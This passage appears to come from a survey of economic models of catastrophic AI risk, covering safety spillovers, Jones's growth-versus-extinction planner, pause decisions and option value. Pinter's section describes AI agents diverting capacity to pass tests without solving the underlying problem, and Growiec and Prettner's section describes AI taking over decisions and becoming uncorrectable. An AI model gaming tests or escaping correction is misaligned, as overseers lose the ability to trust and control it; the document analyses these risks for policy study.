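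Suppose the developer in the example publishes its safety method. Four rivals with identical projects could each adopt it for 3, which would save society 400 of expected loss per rival. This spillover is worth 1,588 to society, net of adoption costs. The developer gains only 3.2, from the lower risk that its rivals' disasters will harm it, and it gives up any advantage it had from being the safest. Charging the developer in full for its own risk would not give it a reason to publish, so safety research needs separate support.

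But support for safety research isn't enough either. A rival that adopts the free method spends 3 and saves itself 0.8, so it won't adopt the method without a charge or a rule. A government that only funded safety research could end up with excellent methods that nobody uses. With the full charge, each rival would save about 400 by adopting the method and would be willing to pay for it. The developer might then sell the method, though it would face the problem Arrow described with selling information.

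Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out who pays for safety in a supply chain. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then choose how much further safety training to do and how much to sell. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency pays for it, not the provider. Each additional batch of training data lowers the accident rate by less than the one before.

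The firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. Tsoy's formula for profits suggests this is because a firm earns more when its own costs fall and less when its rivals' costs fall, so some of what it gains from having fewer accidents comes at its rivals' expense. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it can bargain for don't cover all the value that its safety training creates for the firms and their customers.

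In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms raises safety investment. A strict standard also cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market, much as the full risk charge stopped the project in the example. Tsoy models ordinary accidents and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Travel agencies invest in safety because they lose customers when they give bad advice, but that incentive is much weaker for a disaster that would mostly kill people who were not their customers. Tsoy's result for the provider is therefore more relevant to catastrophic risk.

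### Copies carry the risk with them

Some of the uncaptured benefit reaches the public through rivals who copy the system. If the system is dangerous, each copy can cause a catastrophe of its own.

Suppose that 400 of the 950 in uncaptured benefit comes from two rivals that copy the system, 200 from each. The original developer spends the 15 on safety, but the copiers don't, so each copy adds a 1 percent chance of the 50,000 loss. Each copy therefore brings 200 of benefit and 500 of expected loss. The added risk from the two copies lowers the project's value to society from 855 to −145, despite the original developer's spending on safety.

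If the copiers took the same precautions, each would add 100 of expected loss and 15 of cost, and the whole project would be worth 625. A subsidy for capability research could therefore do good or harm depending on how careful the copiers are, which the developer receiving it can't control. Rewarding a developer for the value it gives its own users at least avoids paying it to spread the risk.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for laboratories to pool data and computing power, and charges them a fee. Pooling speeds up progress and so adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the fee is just large enough to cover the added risk. Laboratories join because deals between themselves would be expensive to negotiate and verify, and cheating would shut them out of later deals. This assumes that pooling is worth far more to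 them than the fee. The money raised would not make the faster progress any safer, so the fee lowers the risk only if it deters some laboratories from pooling.

Gan concludes, more surprisingly, that sharing capability research completely would slow the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a prize to race for. Each laboratory's research would also advance all of them, so each would bear all the risk that its research added to the group. In the model, the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace.

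Real sharing is slower and patchier than this, as Gan acknowledges. Laboratories publish late, keep some results to themselves, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Gan also models catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, which depends on what the laboratories themselves build. Sharing capability looks much better as a remedy for racing than for misuse, because universal access increases the danger that someone will use a published method to make a weapon.

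### A charge on capacity, and money for checking

Even the direction of the correction can be hard to guess. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that buy AI capacity and hand it over to AI agents. The agents divide it between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns them credit, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's income. Investors take the chance of that loss as given, so they ignore their own contribution to it.

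Market forces partly limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. Diversion makes useful AI scarce and lowers wages, both of which make an additional unit of useful work more profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them an incentive to return to useful work. The risk of a common loss weakens that incentive because it threatens profits but not the agents' test scores.

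With only one industry, firms build too much AI, provided that this feedback from risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's illustration, they install a capacity of 1 when 0.86 would be best. With two industries (Pinter uses software and consumer devices), firms can build too little in one of them. In the numerical example, agents in the first industry divert about 61 percent of their capacity from useful work, and those in the second only 0.25 percent. More AI in the second industry makes the first industry's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the first industry's agents back to useful work. A small charge on capacity in the first industry therefore makes people better off, while a charge in the second makes them worse off.

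Using the one-industry model, Pinter also considers care, in the form of checks such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. Spending more on checks without changing capacity doesn't always help, because better-behaved agents produce more, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable again. But moving a little money from capacity to checks does help, because useful output stays about the same while the agents divert less, making the common loss less likely.

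These are separate results, and Pinter doesn't show that moving money to checks would help in the two-industry economy, where part of the problem is too little capacity. But the first result shows that an industry with a dangerous side effect can be too small, and the second shows that the same total budget can do more good if split differently. A single tax on the amount of AI would not make both corrections. The losses in the model are also much milder than extinction, since people survive and keep part of their income.

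### When subtraction is the best available

The case for netting is strongest where nobody can change or measure the amount of care. If no precaution existed in the worked example, the risk would be 1 percent whatever the developer did. Scale would be the only decision, as it was for the beekeeper with one kind of bee, and the net externality would be +451. Society would gain 470 if the developer were left alone. A tax that charged the developer for the full risk would stop the project and lose that 470, more than the 385 lost by neglecting safety in the original example.

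The same holds if precautions exist but the regulator can't tell who has taken them. A charge based on the industry's average risk would fall equally on careful and careless developers, so it would discourage AI without encouraging safety. Faivre and Cen list measurement among the main difficulties with taxing AI, along with lost innovation and leakage, where the taxed activity moves elsewhere. Leakage matters particularly for catastrophic risk because, if the developer builds the same system abroad, the taxing country loses the jobs and tax revenue but keeps its share of the risk.

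Imperfect measurement can be worse than none. Suppose the government inspects the developer and fines it 100 for failing. The inspection catches half of careless developers but wrongly fails one in ten careful ones. A careful developer then expects to lose 5.2 and a careless one 31, so neither builds, and society loses the 470 it would have had without inspection. With a fine of 40, the careful developer would expect to make 0.8 and the careless one to lose 1, so only the careful one would build. But to choose that fine, the government would have to know how often its inspections were wrong and how much profit the developer expected.

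Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study when inspecting AI companies is worthwhile. In their model, two companies compete for a prize, and a company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the model's payoffs imply that the companies would do better as a group by being careful once the risk exceeds about 33 percent. Without inspection, they choose to be careful only above about 78 percent. Between those figures, a regulator that catches careless companies improves the outcome. Below 33 percent, forcing companies to be careful lowers their combined payoff, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. The model counts only the companies' own payoffs, and the 33 percent threshold would be far lower if it also counted outsiders' lives.

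Bova and colleagues also find that paying private inspectors only for the careless companies they catch doesn't work. Companies watch how hard the inspectors are trying, so if good inspectors frighten every company into being careful, there is nobody left to catch and the inspectors earn nothing for their effort. Bova and colleagues would instead pay inspectors regularly and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found.

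Pinter's example also lends some support to crude taxes. The ideal charge falls only on the industry whose agents do most of the diverting. But a regulator who couldn't tell the two industries apart could charge both equally and still get about three-quarters as much gain per unit of charge. Charging only the wrong industry would do harm. The equal charge also helped in all 27 versions Pinter tried, which varied how much the agents value cheating. So when a regulator is unsure which industry is more dangerous, a uniform tax on scale may be safer than a targeted tax that could fall on the wrong one.

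How far this applies to frontier AI depends on whether developers' care is fixed or invisible. Companies can change how much care they take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. A regulator can also see some of this care, such as the tests a company runs before release or the computing power it devotes to safety. But nobody can see well how much these measures lower the risk, and according to the report, there is little evidence on how effective the voluntary ones are in the long run.

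In the worked example, that would mean a regulator could check that the developer had spent the 15 but not that the risk had fallen to 0.2 percent. Requiring the spending would still be a good bet. It costs 15 and saves 400 if it works, so it is worthwhile on average if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of working. If the spending failed to reduce the risk, the developer would still make a small profit and go on to build the system.

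## Weighing growth against extinction for society as a whole

Like Epoch AI's GATE, studies that weigh growth against extinction use a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone. The planner counts all the benefits that developers don't capture, as well as the expected loss they ignore. If the planner still chose not to build AI, large spillovers would not be a reason to build it, because the planner would already have counted them.

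In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, who later estimated how much to spend on AI safety, works out how such a planner would trade faster growth against a risk of extinction. The figures here come from the earlier version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

### How long to leave it running

Jones imagines an AI that society can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years the planner switches it off, and the survivors' consumption stays constant. For simplicity, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the planner in effect faces the risk of extinction only once.

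Consumption after T years is c = c0e^(gT), where c0 is consumption today, and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and let death have a utility of zero. The planner chooses T to maximize:

e^(−δT) × u(c0e^(gT))

The full expression also includes population size and the value of future years. Both multiply the value of every option by the same amount, so neither affects the choice. Future people would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but they would also enjoy the higher consumption if no catastrophe occurred.

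Running the AI a little longer costs a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar is worth u′(c) in utility. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, or δu(c) = gcu′(c). Dividing both sides by δcu′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(cu′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the average American. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million and she has forty years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000.

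Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, so g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, is only 6 times annual consumption today, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. The planner switches the AI off when v reaches 10.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, and she never starts. With 10 percent growth from AI, the highest risk at which she would start is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. That limit falls to 0.8 percent with 5 percent growth and rises to 5 percent with 30 percent growth.

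How long she runs it depends on how quickly v rises. Under log utility, which economists often assume, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v rises by g each year. She stops when 6 + gT = g/δ, so:

T = 1/δ − 6/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

After forty years, consumption has risen by a factor of e^4, or about 55. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Humanity's chance of surviving those forty years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

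Her gain is smaller than the 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. Expected utility rises 12 percent, from 6 to 0.67 × 10, or 6.7. A guaranteed doubling of consumption would be just as good. The forty-year figure is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the yearly risk is 1.5 percent, she runs the AI for less than seven years. If the risk stays at 1 percent but a year of life is worth 9 years of consumption, she runs it for ten.

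### A ceiling on satisfaction

Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Log utility has a γ of 1, so a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The table shows utility at several levels of consumption when a year of life is worth 6 today:

| Consumption relative to today | Utility if γ is 1 | Utility if γ is 2 |
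|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

When γ is 2, a person's utility from a year of life cannot exceed 7, however much they consume. The average American today is already at 6, so even unlimited consumption could make a year of her life only one-sixth better, whereas she would lose all 6 units if she lost the year. A planner acting for her should therefore be cautious.

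Jones's results show the difference. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner's best choices are:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption relative to today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3 come from Jones's paper, and the row for 1.5 is calculated with his formula. If γ is 2, the planner values the whole 4.5-year gamble about as much as a guaranteed 9 percent rise in consumption.

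Jones then asks about a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. Here the planner chooses between using AI permanently and never using it, and the extinction risk comes once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk the planner would accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
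|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, the planner would refuse a singularity that carried a risk above 7.1 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise utility from 6 toward 7 anyway, and with Jones's discounting, utility would average 6.5 over the future. A singularity would raise that average to 7, so the highest risk she would accept is 1 − 6.5/7.

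Growth of 10 percent a year achieves most of that gain, raising the average to about 6.8. In Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), Jones says that growth at that rate "would be just as good as a singularity".

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust log utility at extreme levels of wealth, even if it describes ordinary choices well. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), puts measured risk aversion (γ) at around 1.5, which implies a ceiling. But those measurements come from people choosing among incomes that exist today, and nobody has observed how people value consuming 55 times as much.

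The economist Philip Trammell has also questioned whether the ceiling on utility is fixed. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics or a plane ticket. If new products keep improving the best life that money can buy, the ceiling rises, and an AI that invents many new products would be worth more than the table suggests. Jones leaves this out by assuming that utility depends only on the amount people consume.

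### Longer lives

The last two columns of that table show the effect of AI also halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest risk the planner would accept rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent if γ is 3.

Almost all of this comes from the longer lives. Applying Jones's formula to an AI that halved the death rate but added no growth gives a limit of about 26 percent if γ is 2. More spending can raise satisfaction in any one year only up to a ceiling, while the number of years has no such limit. The thousandth dollar of a day's spending adds far less than another day of life.

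Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". If AI adds half a percentage point to the annual risk of extinction and takes half a point off the ordinary death rate, each person's chance of dying in a given year stays the same. A person who cared only about her own survival would therefore not object, and any growth AI brings is a pure gain.

Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post about Jones's paper, attributes to Jones a short calculation that shows where the numbers come from. Suppose a person discounts her future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. If each year of life has the same value, the rest of her life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. She would accept a one-time risk of death of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, to get it.

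The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk from AI at 10 percent. If γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, even a singularity would not justify that risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner would accept a risk well above 10 percent. Whether AI's benefits exceed its risks at the median estimate therefore depends much more on medicine than on GDP.

But Jones assumes the halved death rate rather than estimating it, and he attributes all of the reduction to the dangerous AI. If a safer, narrower system could find most of the same cures, only the remaining cures should count in the dangerous system's favor. Suppose the safer system would lower the death rate to 0.6 percent and the dangerous one to 0.5 percent, and both would bring 10 percent growth. With γ still at 2, Jones's formula implies that the planner would accept an extra extinction risk of only about 6 percent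 to use the dangerous system instead. The comparison also depends on how many people would die while society waited for a safer system.

The effect of giving future generations more weight depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the planner becomes more cautious, because extinction would be a greater loss. With a singularity and a γ of 2, Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI halves the death rate, the limit instead rises from 30 to 91 percent.

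The 91 percent figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and his planner values every additional person in full. In another version, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, so the population only doubles. With no discounting, the planner would still accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

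harsimony makes the role of population explicit by letting AI raise its growth rate directly, from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk rises from 30 to 52 percent, and with fast enough population growth the planner would accept any risk at all. harsimony then lets each additional person count for less, in the same way that each additional dollar does. With today's population as the starting point, the acceptable risk falls to 8 percent and barely changes with population growth.

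The planner's answer ranges from 8 to 52 percent, depending on whether she thinks creating more people is good. Economics cannot settle that question, and many people who want AI to cure cancer have never considered it. For them, the 25 percent from the single-person calculation is a better guide than either extreme.

### What Houlden's extension changes

In Jones's switch-on, switch-off model, AI is the only source of growth. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without it and spreads the extinction risk over time. In the case closest to Jones's forty-year run, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. (Houlden starts from 37 rather than 40 because he sets γ at 1.01 instead of 1.)

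Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in two ways. AI now adds 8 points of growth rather than 10. A catastrophe also destroys a better future, because survivors would have gone on getting richer. With log utility and a discount rate of ρ, the best running time in a model of this kind is:

T = (g − 0.02)/(δg) − 6/g − 0.02/(ρg)

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the planner would run the AI for 80 − 60 − 5 = 15 years, with a 14 percent chance of extinction rather than one in three. At 2 percent, the planner would run it for 10 years. At 1 percent the answer is zero years, so a planner who cares a lot about the future would not switch the AI on at all.

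Ordinary growth matters even more when utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2, then by the same reasoning the planner should never run the AI unless she discounts the future by more than 7 percent a year, far above the 2 to 3.5 percent that Houlden gives for the American and British governments. Jones's figures of 4.5 years and 4 percent risk therefore depend on his assumption that the economy would not grow without AI. Subtracting 2 points of ordinary growth matters much less if AI growth is faster, for example 30 percent.

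Houlden also asks whether a pause is worthwhile. He assumes that AI would bring 30 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk, and that a six-month pause for safety work would lower the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the other cases, it slightly lowers that value because it delays growth.

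A more risk-averse planner gains less from a pause because she would run the AI for only a few years anyway. That leaves little total risk for the pause to reduce, and she still has to wait six months for the growth.

He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If each year of pausing cuts the risk by about 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 percent a year to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. Houlden originally found pausing worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

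In August 2025 Houlden corrected this result. His code had picked the best pause among nearby options and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the original result was not to pause. He left the old table in the post, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate the case for pausing.

Both versions assume that risk falls because time passes. Houlden notes that a pause would do little without investment in safety. He leaves out what society might learn about the risk during the pause, which could be worth more than the reduction in risk.

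### When AI takes over the decisions

Jones's planner can always switch the AI off and keep the wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that nobody can switch off. They start with transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the risk into four steps. Let p1 be the probability that such AI arrives, p2 the probability that it then takes over the main decisions, p3 the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p4 the probability that its goals begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The chance of disaster is:

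p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

If each probability is one-half, the result is 12.5 percent plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent, and a third of that danger comes after a successful start. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways this later danger could arise. Fast growth might slowly build up pollution or other side effects that the AI ignores, or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

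They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because otherwise people would have to approve decisions, which would slow everything down. If they are right, the growth and the danger come from the same event, so no regulator could remove the danger and keep the growth. Their planner compares growth of about 1.75 percent a year without a takeover with 5 to 40 percent after one.

With γ = 2, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after a takeover, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of only about one in 100,000. She would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 379 years later. If the risk rose steadily as consumption grew, she would never accept it. With log utility, she would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent, or certain extinction in 42 years.

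Jones's limit for a γ of 2 is about 5 percent, roughly 5,000 times Growiec and Prettner's one in 100,000. Most of the gap comes from the different values they place on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times as high. If γ is 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. At $40,000 of consumption a year, that is nearly $2 billion. People who take dangerous jobs for a few thousand dollars more a year clearly don't value their lives that highly.

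Changing only this value so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption raises the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent, close to Jones's answer. So their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable follows mainly from how they set the zero point of utility, although they suggest it follows from realistic risk aversion.

Another of Growiec and Prettner's assumptions works in the opposite direction, making a takeover look like a better gamble. Their calculation assumes that the only alternative is growth at the past rate of 1.75 percent, but AI that people still controlled might bring much faster growth, as they themselves expect. If it brought 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk of a takeover, with the corrected value of life, would fall from 8 percent to 2 percent.

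Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to remove the danger. With log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, people would permanently give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result is much less sensitive to the value of life. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, they would still give up about 80 percent.

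Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is less extreme than it sounds. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so people would always be about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The first years would be the hardest, since an American who now consumes $40,000 would have to live on about $5,000.

The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Even if spending has since grown a thousandfold, it would still be a tiny fraction of what their planner would pay.

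### Who takes the gamble

All of these models use one representative person, who receives the average gain and bears the average risk. Jones shows what this hides. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is her consumption relative to the American average. A poorer person has less to lose and values extra consumption more, so she would want to run the AI for longer. With 10 percent growth for everyone and a 1 percent yearly risk, Jones's rule gives:

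| Current consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Preferred years of running AI | Chance of extinction she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

The three people cannot each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill all of them. If society runs the AI for 4.5 years, the average person gets her choice, the richest faces a risk she would have refused, and the poorest misses seven years of growth she wanted. The differences between countries are larger. People in the poorest countries have the most to gain from growth, but few of them have any say in what American and Chinese laboratories build.

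The table also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If a clerk who consumes $40,000 gets raises of only 2 percent a year while the owners of AI companies collect the rest of the growth, she should accept a yearly risk of at most 2/6 of a percent. The planner's total can be strongly positive even if most people would vote against the gamble, and the planner maximizes that total without needing their consent.

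Jones also notes that many people think a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. His planner treats the two outcomes as equal, since each person's chance of dying is the same. If extinction is worse, because it also ends every family, language and institution, his limits on acceptable risk are too high. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research on why natural selection should have made people more averse to risks that strike everyone at once than to equal risks that strike individuals separately.

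### The growth and the risk

Nobody has measured g or δ for advanced AI. Jones calls his 1 and 2 percent risks "completely made up". He chose 10 percent growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He told Stanford GSB Insights that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

Growth and risk are probably linked, since an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also more likely to be able to destroy it. Combining a high estimate of one with a low estimate of the other can therefore mislead. An AI that brought 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk would pass Jones's test, but one that brought 30 percent growth and a 6 percent yearly risk would fail it.

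Jones also leaves out safety spending. He suggests that delaying AI may be best while spending can still lower the risk, and that his calculation applies once the risk can't be lowered any further. If he is right, a risk that passes his test may still be worth reducing first.

### A planner's answer in a race

Even if the planner decided that AI was worth running for 4.5 years, nothing in the model suggests that companies would stop after 4.5 years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two competitors who would both suffer if either one caused a disaster. The planner deploys AI only when its value V exceeds

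(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that it goes safely, and D is the loss to each competitor if it doesn't. She counts D twice because both would bear it.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 90 percent and D is 100. The planner waits until AI is worth (10 + 20)/0.9, or about 33. A competitor who ignored the loss to the other would deploy at (10 + 10)/0.9, or about 22. Fear of being second can make competitors deploy even earlier. In this model, competitors have the strongest incentive to race when they worry most about extinction and think their rival is careless, because they most want to keep that rival from deploying first.

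Public pressure may not correct this. In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), people who face a risk of extinction become more impatient because they are less sure of having a future to save for. As the threat grows, they become less willing to pay now to prevent it. A planner with a fixed discount rate would spend more on safety as the danger grew, even though the public might want to spend less.

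## Allowing for a loss that cannot be undone

The planners in these growth models know the odds of extinction before they choose, so they have no reason to wait for more evidence. A real government doesn't know the odds but might learn more about them in a few years. Whether it should wait depends on what it would lose by waiting and which mistakes it could correct later.

### A late benefit and a lost future

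Suppose AI will produce a cheap treatment for heart failure, and a pause delays it from 2032 to 2034. Patients who die in those two years miss its benefits, but later patients still get it. At a 5 percent discount rate, benefits worth $1,000 billion are still worth about $950 billion if they all start a year late. If humanity died out in 2032, nobody would get the treatment or benefit from any other technology.

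The patients' deaths are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't set extinction apart. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Two of his other definitions are more useful. An irreversible step can close off choices that people might want later, or it can destroy something unlike anything that remains, and extinction does both.

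Extinction also rules out compensation afterward, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Subtracting one person's harm from another's benefit is easiest to defend when the winners could pay the losers and still come out ahead. The beekeeper's neighbor could easily pay his stung pickers by selling his extra apples. A developer could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, but compensating every American for a 1 percent risk would cost $34 trillion, which no developer has.

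Insurance fails for a similar reason. A fire insurer can pay for the houses that burn because most houses don't burn in the same year. Extinction would kill policyholders and insurers at once, leaving no one to pay or receive compensation.

People normally find out what is wrong with a technology by using it, and then they fix it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) gives two examples, both invented by the chemist Thomas Midgley. Freon damaged the ozone layer and leaded petrol poisoned people, and governments eventually forced a switch to substitutes. Switching is sometimes much harder. Companies built nuclear power stations around light-water reactors because the navy had chosen them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were cheaper to run at first and probably safer. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in the 1970s, the other designs had fallen far behind.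 Even then, people survived the mistake and could have paid to correct it.

Some catastrophes would leave survivors who could not undo the damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If people permanently lost control of their future to an AI system, for example, they would know what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it.

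### What it is worth to wait and see

Economists worked out how to allow for irreversible decisions while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its value if left wild was still unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who replaces each unknown with its average value and compares the totals will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she is not risk-averse.

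The average leaves out the extra value of keeping the forest while the planner learns what it is worth. If she keeps it this year and then learns that it is worthless, she can still build the road, but once she builds the road she can't get the forest back, even if she learns that it was precious. Economists call this extra value option value (Arrow and Fisher's version is usually called quasi-option value).

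The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose the system would bring a benefit of 1,000, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 15,000. The system is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Waiting one period reduces the weight of all later benefits and losses by a tenth.

| Choice | Value if safe | Value if risky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,000 | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | 250 |
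| Wait, find out which it is, then decide | 900 | 0 (not built) | 450 |
| Wait, find out nothing, then build | 900 | −450 | 225 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is worth 250, so the system passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting to find out is worth 450, because a short delay lets the planner avoid the bad half of the gamble. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would compare 250 with 225, the value of waiting without learning, and build. The option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 450 − 225 = 225. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on the irreversible step. Subtracting this tax from the value of building now leaves 25, so the same planner would compare 25 with 225 and wait.

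As a general rule, according to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an irreversible project should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferral costs 25 and the information is worth 225. The gap narrows as the delay becomes longer or more damaging. If waiting destroyed half the benefit, it would be worth 0.5 × 500, or 250, the same as building at once. If it destroyed more than half, the planner should build at once.

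Tests are unlikely to be perfect, but waiting is still better than building now if they are fairly accurate. Suppose they are right 80 percent of the time. If they come back clean, there is still a 20 percent chance that the system is the risky kind, and building it is worth 0.9 × (1,000 − 300), or 630. If they come back bad, the planner doesn't build. Half of all results are clean, so waiting is worth 315, compared with 250 for building now. Tests that are right less than about 70 percent of the time aren't worth waiting for.

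Information is also worthless if it couldn't change the decision. Suppose the risky kind of system carried a 2 percent risk instead of 10. Its expected loss would be 300, so the planner would build it even if she knew it was the risky kind, and she would only lose a tenth of the value by waiting. Arrow and Fisher stated that an irreversible action may still be the right one. In their account, irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and the planner weighs that lower benefit against the costs as usual.

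Option value varies widely in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. In that study, uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered much less than correctly valuing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for committing at once, rather than a year later when they knew more, came to over 75 percent of what they would pay for the clean-up. The Costa Rican result is a useful warning for AI, because if L is a hundred times too low, the calculation will still be wrong even with the right option value.

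### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

In the worked example, the planner either builds or waits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), she can spread a new technology gradually through the economy. Each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of those sectors can go back to the old technology and some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of a sector that can't is a school system that already depends on chatbots when it finds out that they harm learning.

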